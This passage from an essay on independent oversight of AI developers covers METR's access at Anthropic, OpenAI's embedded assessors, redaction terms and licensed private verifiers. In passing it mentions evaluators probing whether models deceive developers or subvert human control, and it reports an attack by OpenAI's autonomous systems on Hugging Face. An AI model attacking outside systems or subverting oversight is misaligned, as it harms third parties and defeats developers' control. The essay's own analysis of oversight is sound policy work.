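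Finally, she can complain to the French coordinator that OpenAI is breaching its duties under the DSA. The complaint may contribute to an investigation, but it will not get her a ruling on the sentence about fraud. No outside body offers her a quick, free way to dispute that sentence, even one that doesn't bind the company.

### METR's staff inside Anthropic

AI companies have given some outsiders much more access than the DSA requires, though to look for other problems. On 15 October, Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

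Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that the company can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. METR works on site as those examiners do, but it does not have the same powers, because a bank cannot ask its examiner to leave.

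An assessment that METR published on 5 November shows how redaction can work in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks studying how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research and held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers move faster.

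METR could still publish its main conclusions, along with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but cannot check whether the conclusions follow from it. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact "any non-public information", which is much broader than the categories it announced in October. The work began in August, so older terms may have applied. It is not yet clear whether future reports will include more of the evidence under the narrower categories.

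METR was free to disagree with Anthropic, and did so in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted the company's judgement that catastrophic risks from its models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

That is some evidence against Gyges, who answered "No" in September in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026). Gyges argues that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from such work. The point about authority is the strongest, and an unfavourable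 report does not refute it, because METR can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed but cannot make Anthropic act on it.

Money is less of a problem in METR's case because it relies on donations and took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment, only free use of the company's models. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). The experiment with Gujarat's pollution auditors supports that view, although central funding was only one of the changes it tested.

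### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's arrangements have improved since the summer. When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published text, as METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post. In September, OpenAI set out principles for outside assessors, which included time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it is harder to justify for a finding that would only embarrass the company.

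OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations that would work inside the company: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has described its terms in the most detail, in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | OpenAI's internal tests of how its models behave |
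| Payment | None for the autumn assessment, but free use of models | None, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Transluce controls the text, but may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Narrow categories, under the October terms | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Comment on redactions | May say whether they were justified | May say if they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
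| Ending | No announced end date; Anthropic can withdraw access, according to Gyges | After six weeks, with a fuller assessment intended for early 2027 |

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. In return, Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined, and a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, including those the public cannot read. The planned second assessment creates a mild conflict of interest even without a fee, because Transluce needs OpenAI's agreement to do it.

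Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models deceive their developers, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms of the arrangement. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

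Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this resembles contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. Refusing a buyer is a fairly good sign of independence, but a firm that mainly helps a company improve its product does a different job from an auditor.

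Critics compare these arrangements with the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have narrow assignments and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee without prior approval contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this work, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

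The rule about employees seems to me the weakest part of the arrangement. 

An employee who wants to report a problem may not want the company to know, and only weeks earlier OpenAI had fired three people who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two outside evaluators. Still, readers learn more from an assessor that can publish its limits than they did under the June arrangement, in which OpenAI approved the whole text.

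### What these evaluators look for

None of this work would help the architect in Lyon, because the evaluators mostly study whether models could cause very serious harm or act against their developers' wishes, and seldom whether an ordinary answer is true. METR measured the speed of AI research at Anthropic, and it will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful results. Apollo will examine whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce's work comes closest to checking everyday answers, because the internal tests it reviews cover deception and manipulation, but it will judge the quality of those tests and not handle complaints.

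There are good reasons for this focus. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, where only insiders could have seen it. False statements about people are easier to study from outside. A tester with an ordinary account can ask about 500 people whose records are known, repeat each question and count the errors, much as journalists counted missing labels. Unlike tests for child abuse images, this needs no special legal permission.

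Outsiders cannot easily count how often an AI company's users receive false statements about named people, or how many complaints the company rejects. An evaluator with access like an employee's could count both within days. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A yearly count of these false statements that a second evaluator could repeat would meet that standard better than most of what the companies have announced.

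### Licensed private verifiers

A company can withdraw voluntary access whenever it wants. One proposal would give companies a lasting reason to accept outside checks. A government would license private verification bodies, a developer would choose one and submit its system, and approval would give the developer some protection from lawsuits. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, describes a version in which the government decides what results it wants and private regulators compete to find the best way of achieving them.

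California's Senate Bill 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have given the developer a defence in lawsuits over personal injury or property damage. The bill stalled that year. California instead enacted Senate Bill 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but offers no legal protection in return for private certification.

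Private oversight bodies can pay the salaries that AI specialists command, and they can update their tests faster than a legislature can amend a law. A developer that would not volunteer for an inspection might accept one in exchange for lower legal risk.

The main objection is that developers would choose the most lenient verifier. The developer with the riskiest model has the most to gain from legal protection, so it would pay the most for an easy test. A verifier that failed many applicants would lose business, as FTI lost X as a client. Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to many poor investments whose issuers had chosen and paid them.

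Choice causes trouble even if every verifier is honest. Let *a* be the chance that a competent verifier mistakenly approves an unsafe model, and let the developer apply to *n* of them, one after another. If their mistakes are independent, the chance of getting at least one approval is

1 − (1 − *a*)ⁿ.

If five verifiers each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a system, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 41%. A developer could collect four refusals, withhold them, and show a court the one approval. If the verifiers all used similar tests, they would make similar mistakes, and applying to several would help the developer less. But competition among verifiers would then also produce less of the variety that is supposed to justify it.

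Supporters can answer that the government would license the verifiers and could withdraw a licence. That helps only if the government discovers lenient approvals before they lead to a disaster. The DSA's dispute bodies are all certified, yet competition for users still eliminated their fees, which shows how hard it is to control competition through licensing alone.

Better safeguards would limit developers' choice of verifier. A regulator could assign verifiers at random, or at least require developers to disclose every application and refusal. It could also repeat a sample of the tests and make verifiers share liability for careless approvals. Each of these measures would make a voluntary scheme less attractive for developers to join. The size of the legal protection therefore matters a great deal. A DSA audit gives a company no immunity, so a lenient auditor does limited damage. Under a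 scheme like California's, a lenient verifier could also weaken an injured person's case in court.
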